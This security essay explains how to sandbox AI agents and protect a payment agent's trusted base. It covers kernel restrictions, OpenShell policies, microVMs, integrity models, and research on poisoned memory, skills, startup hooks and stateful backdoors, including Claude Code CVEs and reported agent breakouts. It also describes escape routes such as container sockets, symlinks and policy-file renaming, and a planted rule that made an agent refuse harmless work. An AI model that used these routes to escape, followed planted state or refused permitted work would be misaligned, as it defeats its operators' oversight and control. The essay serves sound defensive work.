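File permissions give every program under an account the same access. *Landlock*, a feature of the Linux kernel, lets a program give up access that its account would otherwise have. The program gives the kernel a list of the folders it still needs and the operations it needs in each. The kernel then applies the list to that program and to everything it starts. A program can add restrictions later but cannot lift the ones it has.

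*Seccomp* does something similar for system calls, the requests that programs make to the kernel. The program installs a filter, which the kernel runs on each call. The filter can examine the type of call and its numerical arguments, but it cannot follow a memory address to read a file name. It can forbid mounting disks altogether, but not opening one particular file. Landlock covers files, so sandboxes often use the two together.

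Blocking system calls also exposes less of the kernel to attack, because the agent cannot directly exploit a flaw in a function it cannot call. The agent and the gateway still share a kernel, though. Anderson thought 300,000 instructions were too many to verify, and Linux has tens of millions of lines of source code, although one machine runs only a fraction of them.

### How OpenShell locks some rules and leaves others open

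OpenShell, an open-source runtime from NVIDIA, combines kernel rules with a network proxy. Operators can run a complete agent such as Claude Code or OpenClaw inside it, including the harness. They cannot change the file and process rules after creating the sandbox, but they can change the network rules and the routing of model calls while the agent works.

NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance* gives the order in which the sandbox's supervisor program applies the restrictions:

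1. It sets up the sandbox's network while it still has the privileges to do so.
2. It blocks its own access to dangerous system calls, including those that mount disks or load code into the kernel.
3. It starts a child process, which joins the sandbox's network.
4. The child switches to an ordinary user account.
5. The child turns off core dumps, which would save its memory to disk if it crashed.
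6. The child applies the Landlock file rules.
7. The child applies a longer seccomp filter, which blocks inspecting other processes and creating new user namespaces, among other things.

The order matters because some steps need privileges or files that a later step takes away. For example, switching accounts requires reading the system's list of users, and Landlock may restrict access to that file.

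This procedure also keeps the file and process rules fixed. The kernel attaches them to the agent's process, and Linux has no call that removes them, so an operator can loosen them only by destroying the sandbox and creating another.

The network rules are in the proxy, outside the agent's process. The sandbox has a private network whose only virtual link leads to the proxy, so a program can't bypass the proxy by ignoring its proxy settings. For every new connection, the proxy identifies the program that opened it and checks the program, host and port against the current policy. A policy change takes effect at the next check, without restarting anything inside the sandbox. Whoever can change the policy is therefore part of the trusted base for any claim about where data may go.

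The proxy also hashes each program's file when the program first connects, and refuses further connections if the file changes during the session. This would not catch a program that the agent replaced before that first connection.

Several of OpenShell's defaults favour keeping the agent running over stopping it:

- Landlock runs in a mode called `best_effort`. If the kernel is older than version 5.13 and has no Landlock, the sandbox starts anyway and reports a high-severity finding. The setting `hard_requirement` stops it from starting.
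- If the policy doesn't name a protocol for a host, the proxy checks only the program, host and port, and then lets any data through.
- Even when the policy does name one, the proxy's default is to log forbidden requests and forward them. It blocks them only under the setting `enforce`.

NVIDIA calls it a mistake to turn on `enforce` before observing the agent's traffic, because a wrong rule could block legitimate work. The company running the payment agent can avoid that risk by first running it on a test gateway that has no bank key, then turning on `enforce` before connecting the real gateway.

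### A policy for the accounts-payable agent

NVIDIA's *Customize Sandbox Policies* describes a policy as one file with the static and dynamic parts in separate sections. A policy for the payment agent could look like this, if the payment gateway runs on another machine and a separate program delivers invoices into the agent's workspace:

```yaml
version: 1

# Fixed until someone creates a new sandbox
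filesystem_policy:
  read_only: [/opt/payagent, /usr, /lib, /etc]
  read_write: [/sandbox, /tmp]
process:
  run_as_user: payagent
  run_as_group: payagent
landlock:
  compatibility: hard_requirement

# An operator can change this part during a run
network_policies:
  payment_requests:
    endpoints:
      - host: payments.internal.example
        port: 443
        protocol: rest
        enforcement: enforce
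        rules:
          - allow: { method: POST, path: "/v1/requests" }
          - allow: { method: GET, path: "/v1/requests/*" }
    binaries:
      - path: /usr/bin/python3.12
```

The harness's program files are in `/opt/payagent`, which the agent can read but not change. The agent's notes, skills and working files are in `/sandbox`, which it can write to. According to NVIDIA's *Policy Schema Reference*, the agent cannot access any path that is missing from both the policy's read-only and read-write lists, and a policy that sets the agent to run as root fails validation.

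The network section lets the agent submit a payment request and look up its outcome. The policy doesn't mention the bank or the $500 limit. A network rule can match a request's method, path and query parameters, but the amount is in the body, so the gateway still has to check it. The policy needs no entry for the model because OpenShell handles model calls separately.

If Python is the permitted program, any Python script the agent writes can also send payment requests. The approval claim still holds because the gateway applies the limit to every request, whichever program sent it.

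### Fixing the agent's configuration in the image

NemoClaw, NVIDIA's packaged setup for running OpenClaw inside OpenShell, writes the agent's configuration into the container image when the image is built. Root owns both the configuration file and its folder, so the agent's account can only read them. The agent's notes, sessions and skills go in a different folder, which the agent's account can write to. Changing the configuration requires building a new image.

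This would have limited the effect of the flaw in the guard on OpenClaw's configuration tool. A steered model could still have got its request past the guard, but the kernel would have blocked the change to the file.

The configuration is better protected in a folder outside `/sandbox`, where both Landlock and root ownership prevent the agent from writing to it. OpenShell automatically makes `/sandbox` writable, and Landlock permissions accumulate down a folder tree, so listing `/sandbox/config` as read-only doesn't remove Landlock's write permission. Only root's ownership of the folder would prevent the agent from writing there.

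NVIDIA also lists controls that NemoClaw applies when the container starts. It drops Linux capabilities, the separate privileges that make up root's power. It hardens the search path, making it more difficult for the agent to substitute its own program for a tool of the same name. It also removes build tools such as compilers, but this does little more than inconvenience an attacker, since an agent with Python can still write and run programs.

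### Why keys and the payment gateway belong outside the sandbox

An agent that never holds a key cannot leak it. In OpenShell, the agent sends model requests to a local address, `inference.local`, and OpenShell adds the model provider's key outside the sandbox. For other services, the agent can use a placeholder, which the proxy replaces with the real credential when it forwards the request. If an invoice containing malicious instructions makes the agent email its settings to a stranger, the stranger gets placeholders instead of the credentials.

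This protects the key from theft but doesn't limit what the agent can do with it. If the proxy attached the bank key to every request to the bank, it would also attach the key to a request for a $9,000 payment. The payment gateway avoids this by holding the key itself and using it only after checking the amount.

If the gateway runs on the agent's machine under another account, the approval claim depends on the shared kernel, every privileged program on that machine and whatever confines the agent. Moving the gateway to a separate machine removes all of these from the trusted base for this claim, because an agent that gained root on its own machine could still only send requests to the gateway. The two machines must not share an administrator password or login key, because the agent could use it to take over the gateway's machine.

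Keeping the key in the gateway also makes a mistake in the live network rules less serious. If an operator accidentally allows a connection to the bank, the agent can reach the bank's server but has no key to pay with. The agent could still send supplier data there, so a secrecy claim would depend on the network rules even though the approval claim doesn't.

OpenShell always blocks the kind of address that includes the one from which cloud machines fetch their temporary credentials. It also always blocks the loopback address, which a machine uses to talk to itself, so the agent cannot reach a payment gateway at `localhost`. The gateway needs its own hostname, which may resolve to a private address if the policy lists that exact name.

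A company that does not trust every administrator of the gateway's machine could put the bank key in an enclave, a small sealed virtual machine that root on the surrounding machine cannot read. The limit check would have to move into the enclave too, because otherwise an administrator could change the check and have the enclave authorise any payment. According to AWS's *What is Nitro Enclaves?*, the parent machine needs at least four virtual processors for most Intel and AMD machine types, and the enclave must run Linux.

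### User-space kernels and micro virtual machines

Some companies will want to run the agent and other workloads on one physical machine without relying on a shared Linux kernel. They can use a *user-space kernel*, an ordinary program that handles system calls in the kernel's place. The best known is Google's gVisor. When the agent's code opens a file, gVisor receives the call, does most of the work itself, and makes only a limited set of calls to the real kernel. An attacker would usually have to break gVisor and then exploit a flaw in the real kernel through those calls.

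The extra step slows each system call, so the total slowdown depends on how many calls the work makes. Adding up an invoice runs at nearly full speed, while unpacking an archive with thousands of small files can take much longer. AWS Labs, which publishes Amazon's example code, offers an agent sandbox with a standard tier and a gVisor tier, so an operator can compare the same agent's speed on both.

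A *micro virtual machine* gives the agent its own complete Linux kernel on minimal virtual hardware. An agent that takes over that kernel still controls only its own virtual machine. To escape, it needs a flaw in the hypervisor, an emulated device or the processor. Firecracker, an open-source program from Amazon, emulates only five devices.

Firecracker starts a virtual machine in under 125 milliseconds, adds less than 5 MiB of memory overhead for each one, and can start up to 150 per second on one host. These are the project's own figures, and they exclude the time needed to start Python or load the agent's tools. At that speed, a company that handled 400 invoices a day, each in a fresh virtual machine, would spend less than a minute a day waiting for the machines to start. Anything a doctored invoice left on a virtual machine's disk would be gone before the next invoice, but notes the agent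 keeps elsewhere would survive.

AWS's *Run isolated sandboxes with full lifecycle control* announced a managed version, Lambda MicroVMs, for code written by users or AI. Operators can use it with Claude Managed Agents, Anthropic's agent service. AWS's *Using Lambda MicroVMs as a sandbox for Claude Managed Agents* explains that Anthropic hosts the model and the agent loop, while the customer's virtual machine only carries out tool calls. Code that the agent runs in that virtual machine cannot alter the harness, whereas in OpenShell the harness and the agent's code can share one sandbox. This separation would matter for the payment agent if the company had kept its original design, in which the gateway relied on the harness's reports of approvals.

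Kata Containers, another open-source project, runs containers inside lightweight virtual machines. According to The Stack, Microsoft's Azure uses it to isolate groups of containers, and Google's Agent Sandbox supports both Kata and gVisor. Running Kata on Amazon's container service required renting a whole physical server, because an ordinary rented machine is already a virtual machine.

### AWS's sandboxes and its verified hypervisor

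AWS removed that obstacle in November 2026 with Nitro Sandboxes. AWS says the service gives each container the boundary of a hardware-isolated virtual machine at "near-native performance". Vaughan-Nichols (2026), in *AWS Rolls Out Nitro Sandboxes to Give Containers Their Own VM*, reports that a sandbox takes its processor time and memory from a rented machine but runs beside that machine, not inside it. Nitro, AWS's own hypervisor, separates the two directly. An agent that took over its sandbox's kernel would then have to get past the Nitro hypervisor, not the rented machine's kernel.

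The service is available now at no extra charge and has two modes. The isolated mode protects the rented machine and neighbouring sandboxes from a compromised sandbox. The confidential mode also protects the sandbox from the machine's administrators. The isolated mode is enough for a company that worries only about its agent and malicious skills.

AWS's documentation lists limits that qualify its performance statement. InfoQ's *AWS Nitro Sandboxes Put Each EKS Pod in its Own MicroVM* (2026) reports that sandboxes cannot use a graphics processor directly, that a machine can hold at most five per virtual processor, and that they get half the compute on machines whose processor cores each run two threads. A machine with 16 virtual processors could hold at most 80 agents. These limits should not matter for an agent that reads invoices and calls a model elsewhere, but an operator running heavy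 computations could find the sandbox expensive even though it has no fee.

The strength of any such sandbox depends on its hypervisor. AWS has tried to prove part of Nitro correct, which comes close to Anderson's demand for a mechanism small enough to verify. Saidi, in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, describes a small component through which the rest of the hypervisor must go to reach a virtual machine's memory, processor state or devices. AWS wrote it in Rust, a programming language that rules out many memory errors, and used formal verification, which means mathematical proof that a program meets its specification in every possible state. The proofs cover four properties:

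- No unauthorised party can read or change a virtual machine's private data.
- Each verified call to the engine does exactly what its specification requires.
- The code never fails with a runtime error.
- The code never reads or writes outside the memory it is entitled to use.

The engine is available on machines with AWS's Graviton5 processor. In June, *AWS' powerful Graviton5 CPU makes its debut* (Wheatley, 2026) reported the processor's launch. The proofs cover the calls that start, run and shut down a virtual machine, and assume that the Rust compiler and the hardware work correctly. According to Saidi, AWS plans to extend the proofs to the engine's other major components that affect security, and to let third parties inspect the source code and the proofs.

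If the payment agent and the gateway run in separate virtual machines on one Graviton5 server, these proofs support the assumption that the agent cannot overwrite the gateway's memory. They don't show that the gateway compares amounts correctly, and they don't apply to a sandbox on an older processor.

### Enforcement on separate hardware

Another way to protect the enforcer is to run it on a different computer. Nitro does this for some functions with Nitro Cards, which AWS describes as devices that control the system and handle its input and output independently of the main board and its processors. Code that took over the main processors would still have to attack the cards through the messages they accept.

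NVIDIA (2026) applies the idea to agents in its Open Agent Safety Platform, published in September. The company cites recent reports from leading AI laboratories of agents that broke out of their test environments and reached systems meant to be off limits. Its design runs OpenShell on NVIDIA's Vera processors and a separate monitor, Sentry, on a BlueField-4 card, which has its own processors and sits on the network connection. In NVIDIA's Vera Rubin systems, the card is on the only path between the agent's machine and the model. An agent that escaped OpenShell and took over the machine would still need the card to pass its next request to the model.

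OpenShell is open-source software that anyone can run now. The full platform is a reference design that customers and manufacturers can build from. NVIDIA says the card can enforce rules at the full speed of the network, but this is best treated as a design target until someone measures it on an installed system.

A monitor on the path to the model can also miss what a program does after the agent starts it, because the program can keep running without the model. It could send payment requests all night, and the card would detect them only if that traffic passed through it too. Blocking the model stops the agent from planning its next step, but the approval claim still needs a check on the path to the bank.

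### Mistakes that reopen the base

A strong sandbox doesn't help if the operator leaves the agent another way to change the protected parts. On Linux, permission to delete or rename a file normally comes from the folder that contains it. If root owns the policy file but the agent owns its folder, the agent can't edit the file but can rename it and put a new one in its place. The gateway then opens the replacement and reads a limit of $50,000. If the agent owns the folder above it, the agent may also be able to rename and replace the whole policy folder. Root therefore has to own every folder on the path, or the file has to be somewhere the agent can't reach.

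Operators sometimes give an agent access to the container socket so that it can build and test containers. Programs use this socket to send commands to the container service, which usually runs as root. The agent can therefore start a new container with the machine's entire disk mounted as writable, and edit the policy file from there. Mounting the socket read-only doesn't help, because the agent can still connect to it and send commands. An agent that needs to build containers should have its own container service inside a virtual machine.

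A shared cache can carry a change into the trusted base days after the agent made it. If the agent's sandbox and the company's build server use one cache of downloaded software packages, the agent can replace a library there. The next build puts the altered library into the payment gateway's image, and the company approves the image and records its hash. Every later check then confirms that the altered version is running. The company can prevent this by using separate caches, or by having the build compare each package with a hash recorded where the agent cannot write.

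The hardest mistake to spot is probably giving a helper program more privilege than the agent. Say a helper runs as root and copies the agent's reports into an archive folder that the agent can also write to. The agent can create a symbolic link (a file name that points to another file) from the archive to the policy file. When the helper saves a report under that name, it overwrites the policy file with text the agent chose. OpenShell prevents programs inside the sandbox from gaining extra privileges, but this helper runs outside the sandbox and already has them. If the helper runs under an account that can write only to the archive, the kernel blocks the write to the policy file.

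## Handling state that the agent writes and the platform reads back

A read-only image suits files that the payment agent has no reason to change. Supplier notes, skills and scheduled tasks are harder to handle because the agent has to write them to be useful, and the platform loads them again later. If a doctored invoice misleads the agent even briefly, the agent can save a note that continues to mislead it for months.

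Many coding agents also read a settings file from the project folder they work in. This file can define *hooks*, which are commands that the harness runs automatically at fixed moments, such as the start of a session.

### Biba's rules and the Clark-Wilson model

Computer scientists had rules for mixing trusted and untrusted data long before language models. In 1977 Kenneth Biba, of the American research organisation MITRE, proposed giving every program and every file an integrity level. If *i*(*x*) is the level of *x*, his strict policy has two rules:

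- Program *p* may read file *f* only if *i*(*f*) ≥ *i*(*p*).
- Program *p* may write file *f* only if *i*(*p*) ≥ *i*(*f*).

The first rule keeps unreliable data out of important programs, and the second keeps unreliable programs from altering important files. If everything the claim depends on (*D*) has a high level and everything the agent can write (*W*) has a low one, the rules keep *D* and *W* separate.

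Taken literally, the rules also stop the company from paying anyone. The payment gateway has a high level and the agent's request has a low one, so the gateway is not allowed to read the request.

Biba also described a more lenient policy, the *low-water mark*. A program may read anything, but its level then drops to that of the lowest file it has read, so *i*(*p*) becomes min(*i*(*p*), *i*(*f*)). An agent session that opens an invoice drops to the invoice's level, and every note it writes afterwards gets that level too. This works reasonably well for agent sessions, which are short, but not for the gateway, which would lose the right to write to the payment log as soon as it read its first request.

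In 1987 David Clark and David Wilson published a model for businesses, which cannot avoid taking in untrusted data. The model lets such data into trusted records only through a program that somebody has checked. *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* (Katzke and Ruthberg, 1989) lists the model's nine rules. The system enforces the first four, and people have to verify the other five.

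| Clark-Wilson rule | For the payment agent |
|---|---|
| Users change trusted data only through approved programs | Only the gateway writes payment records |
| Users run only the operations they have permission for | The agent may request a payment but not approve one |
| The system authenticates its users | The gateway checks the manager's signature |
| Only a security officer changes permissions | The agent cannot edit the policy file |
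| A procedure checks trusted data against the real world | A nightly program compares the log with the bank statement |
| Programs leave trusted data in a valid state | No payment goes out without its log entry |
| The system separates duties | Whoever writes the gateway's code does not approve payments |
| Every operation leaves an audit record | The log also includes refused requests |
| Programs validate untrusted input or reject it | The gateway refuses a negative amount or an unknown payee |

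The last rule covers the gateway's checks on the agent's requests. No program can check a note such as "Northfield Paper changed its bank account in March" in the same way, because it cannot tell whether the note is true, mistaken or planted. Clark-Wilson therefore suits state with a narrow format, while free text keeps its low integrity level no matter how carefully a program inspects it.

### Text, settings and code

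A designer can sort agent-written state by how the platform reads it back. The model may receive it as text, the harness may apply it as settings, or a processor may run it as code.

| State | How the platform reads it | What hostile content can do | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory file | Text | Make the agent act on false facts | Record where each note came from |
| Identity files | Text, in every session | Make the agent trust the wrong person | Put the company's instructions in the image and let the agent write only preferences |
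| Skill instructions | Text | Teach the agent a harmful routine | Hold new skills for review |
| Skill scripts | Code | Use all the privileges of the account that runs them | Run them only under the agent's restricted account |
| Plugins and hooks | Code that the harness loads or starts | Take over the harness | Refuse them from the workspace |
| Project settings | Settings | Turn off a check or redirect traffic | Keep security settings outside the workspace |
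| Scheduled jobs | Text if a row holds a message, code if it holds a command | Bring the agent back to an attacker's task | Allow only a time and a message |

A file's format is a poor guide to its class. A skill's instruction file is ordinary text, but on OpenClaw the skill's name also acts as a setting, because a workspace skill replaces a built-in skill of the same name. To classify a file, a designer has to check what each program that opens it does with each field.

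Settings and code can become part of the trusted base, because they change what the harness does without a decision by the model. *Taming OpenClaw* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that OpenClaw's configuration can switch off both the sandbox and the signature check on plugins. An agent that could write those settings could disable both protections without having to persuade anyone.

Skill scripts are also code, but they don't have to enlarge the trusted computing base. The agent can already write and run programs under its own account, so running a skill script under that account gives the agent no new privileges.

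Text affects only what the agent tries to do, so a false note cannot break the approval claim. But the agent can pay smaller bills without approval, and a false note about a supplier's bank account could lead it to send each of those payments to a thief. At ten $300 bills a week, the company would lose $3,000 a week while both security claims held. To prevent this, the company needs the narrower claim that payments can go only to bank accounts already on file.

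Scheduled messages deserve more suspicion than other text. When a timer starts an agent run, the harness may put the stored message where a user's request normally goes, so text the agent wrote earlier looks like an instruction from the user. The harness should label the message as written by the agent, although the model may sometimes ignore the label.

### Project files that Claude Code treated as settings

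Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reads a settings file from the project folder. Teams keep this file in their shared code repository so that every developer gets the same setup, so anyone who can add code to the repository can also change the settings. *Caught in the Hook* (Donenfeld and Vanunu, 2026) describes three flaws that the security firm Check Point found in this arrangement.

One flaw in Claude Code let hooks from a project's settings file run as soon as the user agreed to trust a new folder. The trust prompt mentioned running files "with your permission", which suggested that Claude Code would ask again first. Anthropic fixed this in August 2025 with a more explicit warning.

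The next flaw, CVE-2025-59536, bypassed the warning. A project can list helper programs that connect the agent to outside tools through a standard called the Model Context Protocol, and Claude Code starts these programs itself. Two options in the project's settings file approved them in advance, so the researchers' test program was running before they could read the warning. According to Donenfeld and Vanunu, Anthropic's fix keeps such programs from starting before the user approves, whatever the project's settings contain. NVD's *CVE-2025-59536 Detail* (2025), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, lists 1.0.111 as the first fixed version.

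An attacker could exploit CVE-2026-21852 without running a program. The project's settings file could change the address where Claude Code sent its model requests, and Claude Code began sending them before the user had answered the trust question. Each request contained the user's secret key, so the key went to the attacker's server. With a stolen key, the researchers could read files that other members of the team had uploaded to shared storage. Since version 2.0.65, which NVD's *CVE-2026-21852 Detail* lists as the fix, Claude Code has waited for the user's answer before sending anything.

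A designer can easily miss one of the programs that read state the agent can write. MITRE's *CVE-2025-65099* (2025) records that Claude Code could also trigger project code through plugins for Yarn, a separate program that manages software packages. That code also ran before the user had accepted the folder.

In Biba's terms, a high-integrity program was reading low-integrity files before the user had decided whether to trust them. For the helper programs, the untrusted file even supplied the approval. The later fixes put the user's decision first. This is a sound repair for a developer at a screen, but the developer must still accept or reject a whole folder at once.

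It would help the payment agent much less, because that agent runs overnight with nobody to answer. Consent to a folder also becomes outdated when the agent can write to the folder. If the platform saves the company's decision on Monday to trust the workspace, a hook that the agent adds on Tuesday may run without another prompt. The payment agent's harness should therefore ignore all hooks and security settings in the workspace.

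Ordinary preferences, such as the language of a report, can stay in state the agent can write. A few security settings can too, if they can only make a rule stricter. For example, if the policy file limits unapproved payments to *L*, the agent proposes *M*, and the gateway enforces min(*L*, *M*), then a proposal above *L* changes nothing. A proposal of $0 stops unapproved payments, which is a nuisance but doesn't violate any security claim. This method can't protect a server address, which has no stricter or looser value, so the address has to stay in the trusted computing base.

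### How often planted state works

*Your Agent, Their Asset* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, April 2026) measures what happens when hostile content gets into an agent's stored state. It divides that state into *capability* (skills), *identity* (the persona, the owner's profile and the operating rules) and *knowledge* (memory). These categories depend on what the state is for, not on whether it is text, settings or code. Capability, for example, includes both instructions that the model reads and scripts that it may never read.

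The researchers connected OpenClaw to a real Gmail account, the payment service Stripe in test mode, and the files on a Mac Mini. They defined 12 harmful outcomes, including issuing mass refunds, emailing a passport scan to a stranger, and deleting the agent's whole workspace. For each model, they ran 12 cases with nothing planted and 76 with planted content, and repeated everything five times.

Most attacks had two phases. First, the agent stored something false or somebody installed a bad skill. Then, in a new session, the agent received a harmless-sounding request that made use of it. In one case, the agent stored a false record that it regularly issued refunds. When later asked for the usual refunds, the agent refunded customers in bulk without asking, which it had declined to do before. An attack counted as a success only if the agent acted without asking for confirmation.

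The table gives the success rates in per cent. The last two columns split the capability attacks into instructions and scripts.

| Model | Nothing planted | Knowledge | Identity | Capability | Skill instructions | Skill scripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.7 | 89.2 | 85.4 | 88.5 | 75.0 | 100.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.7 | 83.3 | 75.4 | 71.5 | 40.0 | 98.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 25.0 | 80.8 | 63.1 | 57.7 | 35.0 | 77.1 |
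| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10.0 | 44.2 | 33.1 | 55.4 | 3.3 | 100.0 |

The last two columns are the most useful for drawing a trust boundary. Opus 4.6 almost never followed hostile instructions in a skill, yet it ran the hostile script every time because it did not inspect the script first. A more careful model may well do better on text, but it cannot judge code that it never reads. The account that runs the code therefore has to restrict what the code can do.

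The attack on Opus 4.6 succeeded 80% of the time when the false fact was already in the model's memory file, compared with 40% when the same kind of claim appeared earlier in the same conversation.

These figures probably overstate the danger from a doctored invoice. The test program sent its prompts through Telegram, a channel that OpenClaw's owner would normally use, so the agent had more reason to obey them than to obey an attachment. Installing a bad skill also counted as a successful first phase by definition.

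Wang and colleagues then tried three text defences on Sonnet 4.5: safety facts in the memory file, safety principles among the operating rules, and a skill containing a checklist for use before any serious action. The checklist worked best. It cut the success rate of knowledge attacks from 89.2% to 17.5% and of identity attacks from 85.4% to 9.2%, but capability attacks still succeeded 63.8% of the time. The checklist also had to be in the prompt from the start of the session. When the researchers only installed the skill, the agent didn't load it, and knowledge attacks still succeeded 71.7% of the time.

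A checklist like this takes little effort and is worth having. But it can't support any security claim, because the agent can write to the folder that holds it and nothing forces the model to follow it.

### Hostile guidance at startup

An attacker who can change what the agent regards as normal may not need to supply a false fact. Liu, Tan and colleagues studied skills that register a startup hook on OpenClaw in *Trojan's Whisper* (March 2026). The hook adds a guidance file to the prompt before the user types anything. The guidance reads like ordinary advice on good practice but presents a harmful act as routine. In one example, it described a software project's version history as disposable clutter, and the agent deleted that history when the user later asked for more disk space.

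The researchers built 26 such skills and a simulated home folder for an invented developer, with fake passwords and projects. They tested each skill with two vague requests on six models, for a total of 312 runs. Success rates ranged from 16.0% to 64.2%, depending on the model.

A success did not always mean damage. For ten of the skills the agent had to run a harmful command, but for eight it only had to give unsafe advice, and for the other eight it only had to insert something like an advertisement. Liu and colleagues ran the requests without planted guidance on only one model, DeepSeek-V3, which behaved safely in three of six categories and sometimes misbehaved in the rest. The experiment shows that startup guidance can steer several models, but it doesn't reliably estimate how much harm the guidance added on each.

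The results for automatic skill scanners are more worrying. A scanner that looked for dangerous patterns flagged one of the 26 skills, a two-stage classifier that used Claude also flagged one, and the open-source tool LLM Guard flagged none. A commercial scanner gave the most dangerous group an average risk score of about 20 out of 100, but gave 100 to a well-known self-improvement skill that openly modifies the system. The researchers had refined their skills against a simulated reviewer, so less careful attackers might be caught more often.

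They suggest passing the model only structured fields from a skill, such as tool names and permitted actions, and leaving out the free text. This is close to the Clark-Wilson model, since a program can validate such fields. They acknowledge that it would remove most of what makes skills useful, and they did not test the idea.

Refusing startup hooks is a smaller step. A hook is a program that the platform runs, even though these attacks used it only to add text. Without hooks, a bad skill can still mislead the agent once the agent opens it, but it can't insert guidance at the start of every session.

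### Attacks that wait between sessions

Supplier data can leak through shared memory even if a company never gives one session both the data and a network connection. In *Stateful Agent Backdoors*, Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained models to carry out an attack in stages and track their progress in memory. After a secret trigger, the model recorded that the attack had begun. In a later session with file access, it copied the target data into memory, and in another session with network access, it sent the data out. If the tool it needed was missing, it did the user's work and waited.

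In a test environment built with LangChain, a toolkit for agents, four models completed all the steps in 71.7% to 94.7% of attempts. Two of the models also worked in OpenClaw, where each completed all the steps in 85% of attempts. Without the trigger, the models in the LangChain test attempted the final step in under 1% of cases. The attacker had to supply the model, so the threat applies mainly to companies that download a model from an unknown publisher. The models were small, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and the tests ran under controlled conditions.

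Such an attack doesn't break the approval claim, but it can break a secrecy claim. If one session may read supplier data and another may use the network, the two sessions need separate memories, or a program between them that lets only harmless fields through. The same applies to shared folders. Dai and colleagues make a similar recommendation, but nobody has yet measured how well it works against this attack or how much it reduces the agent's usefulness.

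With the backdoor, a hostile note can come from the model's own training, even if the agent has read no outside text. A platform that marks notes as suspect only after the agent reads outside text would miss such a note, so notes should start with a low integrity level in every session.

### Labelling and restoring memory

The harness, not the model, should record where a note came from, because a misled model may invent a respectable origin. The agent supplies the text and the harness adds the rest:

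```yaml
text: "Northfield Paper changed its bank account in March"
written_by: agent
session: 2026-11-03-14
opened_before_writing: [invoice-2207.pdf]
reviewed_by: none
```

The agent can add notes through a tool but cannot edit these extra fields, so the notes have to be stored outside the workspace. The harness would be in the trusted computing base for any claim about the labels, but it can stay outside for the approval claim, which doesn't depend on them.

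Labels help most after something has gone wrong. If the company learns that invoice 2207 was fake, it can find and remove every note from a session that opened the invoice. A later session may have read one of those notes and written another based on it, so the company has to find these later notes too. It can do this if the list of things each session opened also includes the notes it loaded.

The labels are less useful for deciding what to believe. Under the low-water-mark policy, a session takes the level of the least trusted thing it has read. The payment agent opens an invoice in nearly every session, so almost every note soon has the same low label. The company can slow this down by reading invoices in a separate session that returns only the supplier, the amount and the invoice number to the main one. A person can also raise the level of an important note after checking it another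 way, such as by phoning the supplier.

Snapshots allow recovery from damage that labels cannot undo. In one attack by Wang and colleagues, a script deleted the agent's memory, identity files and skills while the agent returned a good answer to the user's question. A separate program should copy the workspace at regular intervals to a place the agent cannot write to. Keeping several weeks of copies is better than keeping only the latest, since a planted note may go unnoticed for a long time. Restoring a copy needs care because an old version can bring back a bad skill that the company had removed.

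False memories can also make the agent refuse work. Deng and colleagues planted a made-up rule in OpenClaw's memory, and the agent went on rejecting harmless requests in later sessions. Checking the payment agent's two claims would not detect this, but suppliers who don't get paid will usually complain, and the company can then look for the note that caused the refusal.

### Reviewing skills before they load

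Agents and outsiders both write skills, and the platform should not automatically trust either. ClawHub, OpenClaw's public skill marketplace, did not require code review when it opened. *ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) reports that an early audit found 341 malicious skills among 2,857, and that the count of malicious skills later rose to 1,184.

*Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a single user approval can give a skill lasting permission to read and write files, download code and open network connections. The skill format doesn't require skills to declare the access they need in a form the platform must enforce. The same skill may run in a sandbox on one platform and with all the user's privileges on another, so a reviewer cannot tell from the skill alone how much damage it could do.

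For the payment agent, a staged procedure would deal with most of this:

1. The agent writes a new skill into a folder for proposals, which the harness never loads.
2. A reviewer sees the changes since the last approved version, with scripts shown separately from instructions.
3. The reviewer tries the skill on a copy of the agent that has no access to the real gateway.
4. A release program copies the approved version to a read-only folder and records its hash.
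5. The harness loads skills only from that folder and only if the hash matches.

The approval applies to one exact version. If the agent later changes the skill, the new version goes back to the first step. Approved scripts still run under the restricted account, because a reviewer can miss things.

Instructions are harder to review than scripts. The skills in *Trojan's Whisper* looked like normal technical advice, and a tired human reviewer might accept them just as the scanners did. It helps to ask whether a skill tells the agent to act without confirmation or to treat some kind of data as unimportant, since the startup attacks relied on both. Still, the company should expect to approve a bad text skill sooner or later, and should make sure its claims would hold even then.

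### What the restrictions cost a learning agent

A reasonable objection is that an agent that cannot change itself can no longer learn. The best available measurement comes from Wang and colleagues, who added a rule telling the agent to show its owner any change to its memory or identity files that could affect later sessions, and to wait for approval before writing. Across the four models, successful hostile writes fell from 87.0% to 5.0%, but legitimate updates, such as recording a refund policy, fell from 100% to between 0.5% and 13.2%. The models could hardly tell hostile writes from legitimate ones, and Wang and colleagues conclude that the rule effectively freezes the agent.

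I would be wrong to read this as the cost of every possible lock.

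## Changing the trusted base without giving the agent a way in

People will have to change the base, but the agent must not be able to. The payment gateway will need patches, suppliers' bills will outgrow the $500 limit, and the company will want to give the agent new tools. Under the dependency rule, the gateway uses whatever produced its program files, so the source repository, the build server, the signing key and the people who approve releases all belong in *D*. Protecting the running gateway does little good if the agent can write to any of them.

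This path may be easier to attack than the gateway itself, because a build server runs a lot of software that it downloads from outside. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) describes an attack on a coding agent whose developers had put an AI agent with shell access in their build pipeline to sort bug reports, which anyone could submit. This exposed the credentials for publishing Cline, and in February 2026 somebody used one of them to publish an unauthorised version, which stayed up for about eight hours and did little damage. The attacker had added only an installation script, so the main program file was identical to the previous version's. A company that hashed only that file would have missed the change, so a measurement has to cover the whole package.

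### From source code to running gateway

Suppose the gateway has a bug that makes it ignore the currency, so a £450 payment goes out without approval even though it is worth more than $500.

A fix to the trusted base starts in the source repository, where a second person reads it before it can enter the release branch. SLSA (2025), a public framework for protecting software supply chains, added levels for source code in version 1.2. At level 3, the repository enforces the organisation's technical controls, and level 4 adds review by two parties. Reviewers also have to read the build scripts and the list of libraries, since a change to either can alter the finished program.

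Next, two build servers with different administrators each build the image from the reviewed source. A *reproducible build* gives the same bytes every time, so if an attacker who controls one server alters its image, the hashes of the two images will differ. Making a build reproducible takes some work because build tools often insert dates and folder names into their output. Comparing the hashes won't reveal a bad library that both servers download, so the build has to check each library against a recorded hash.

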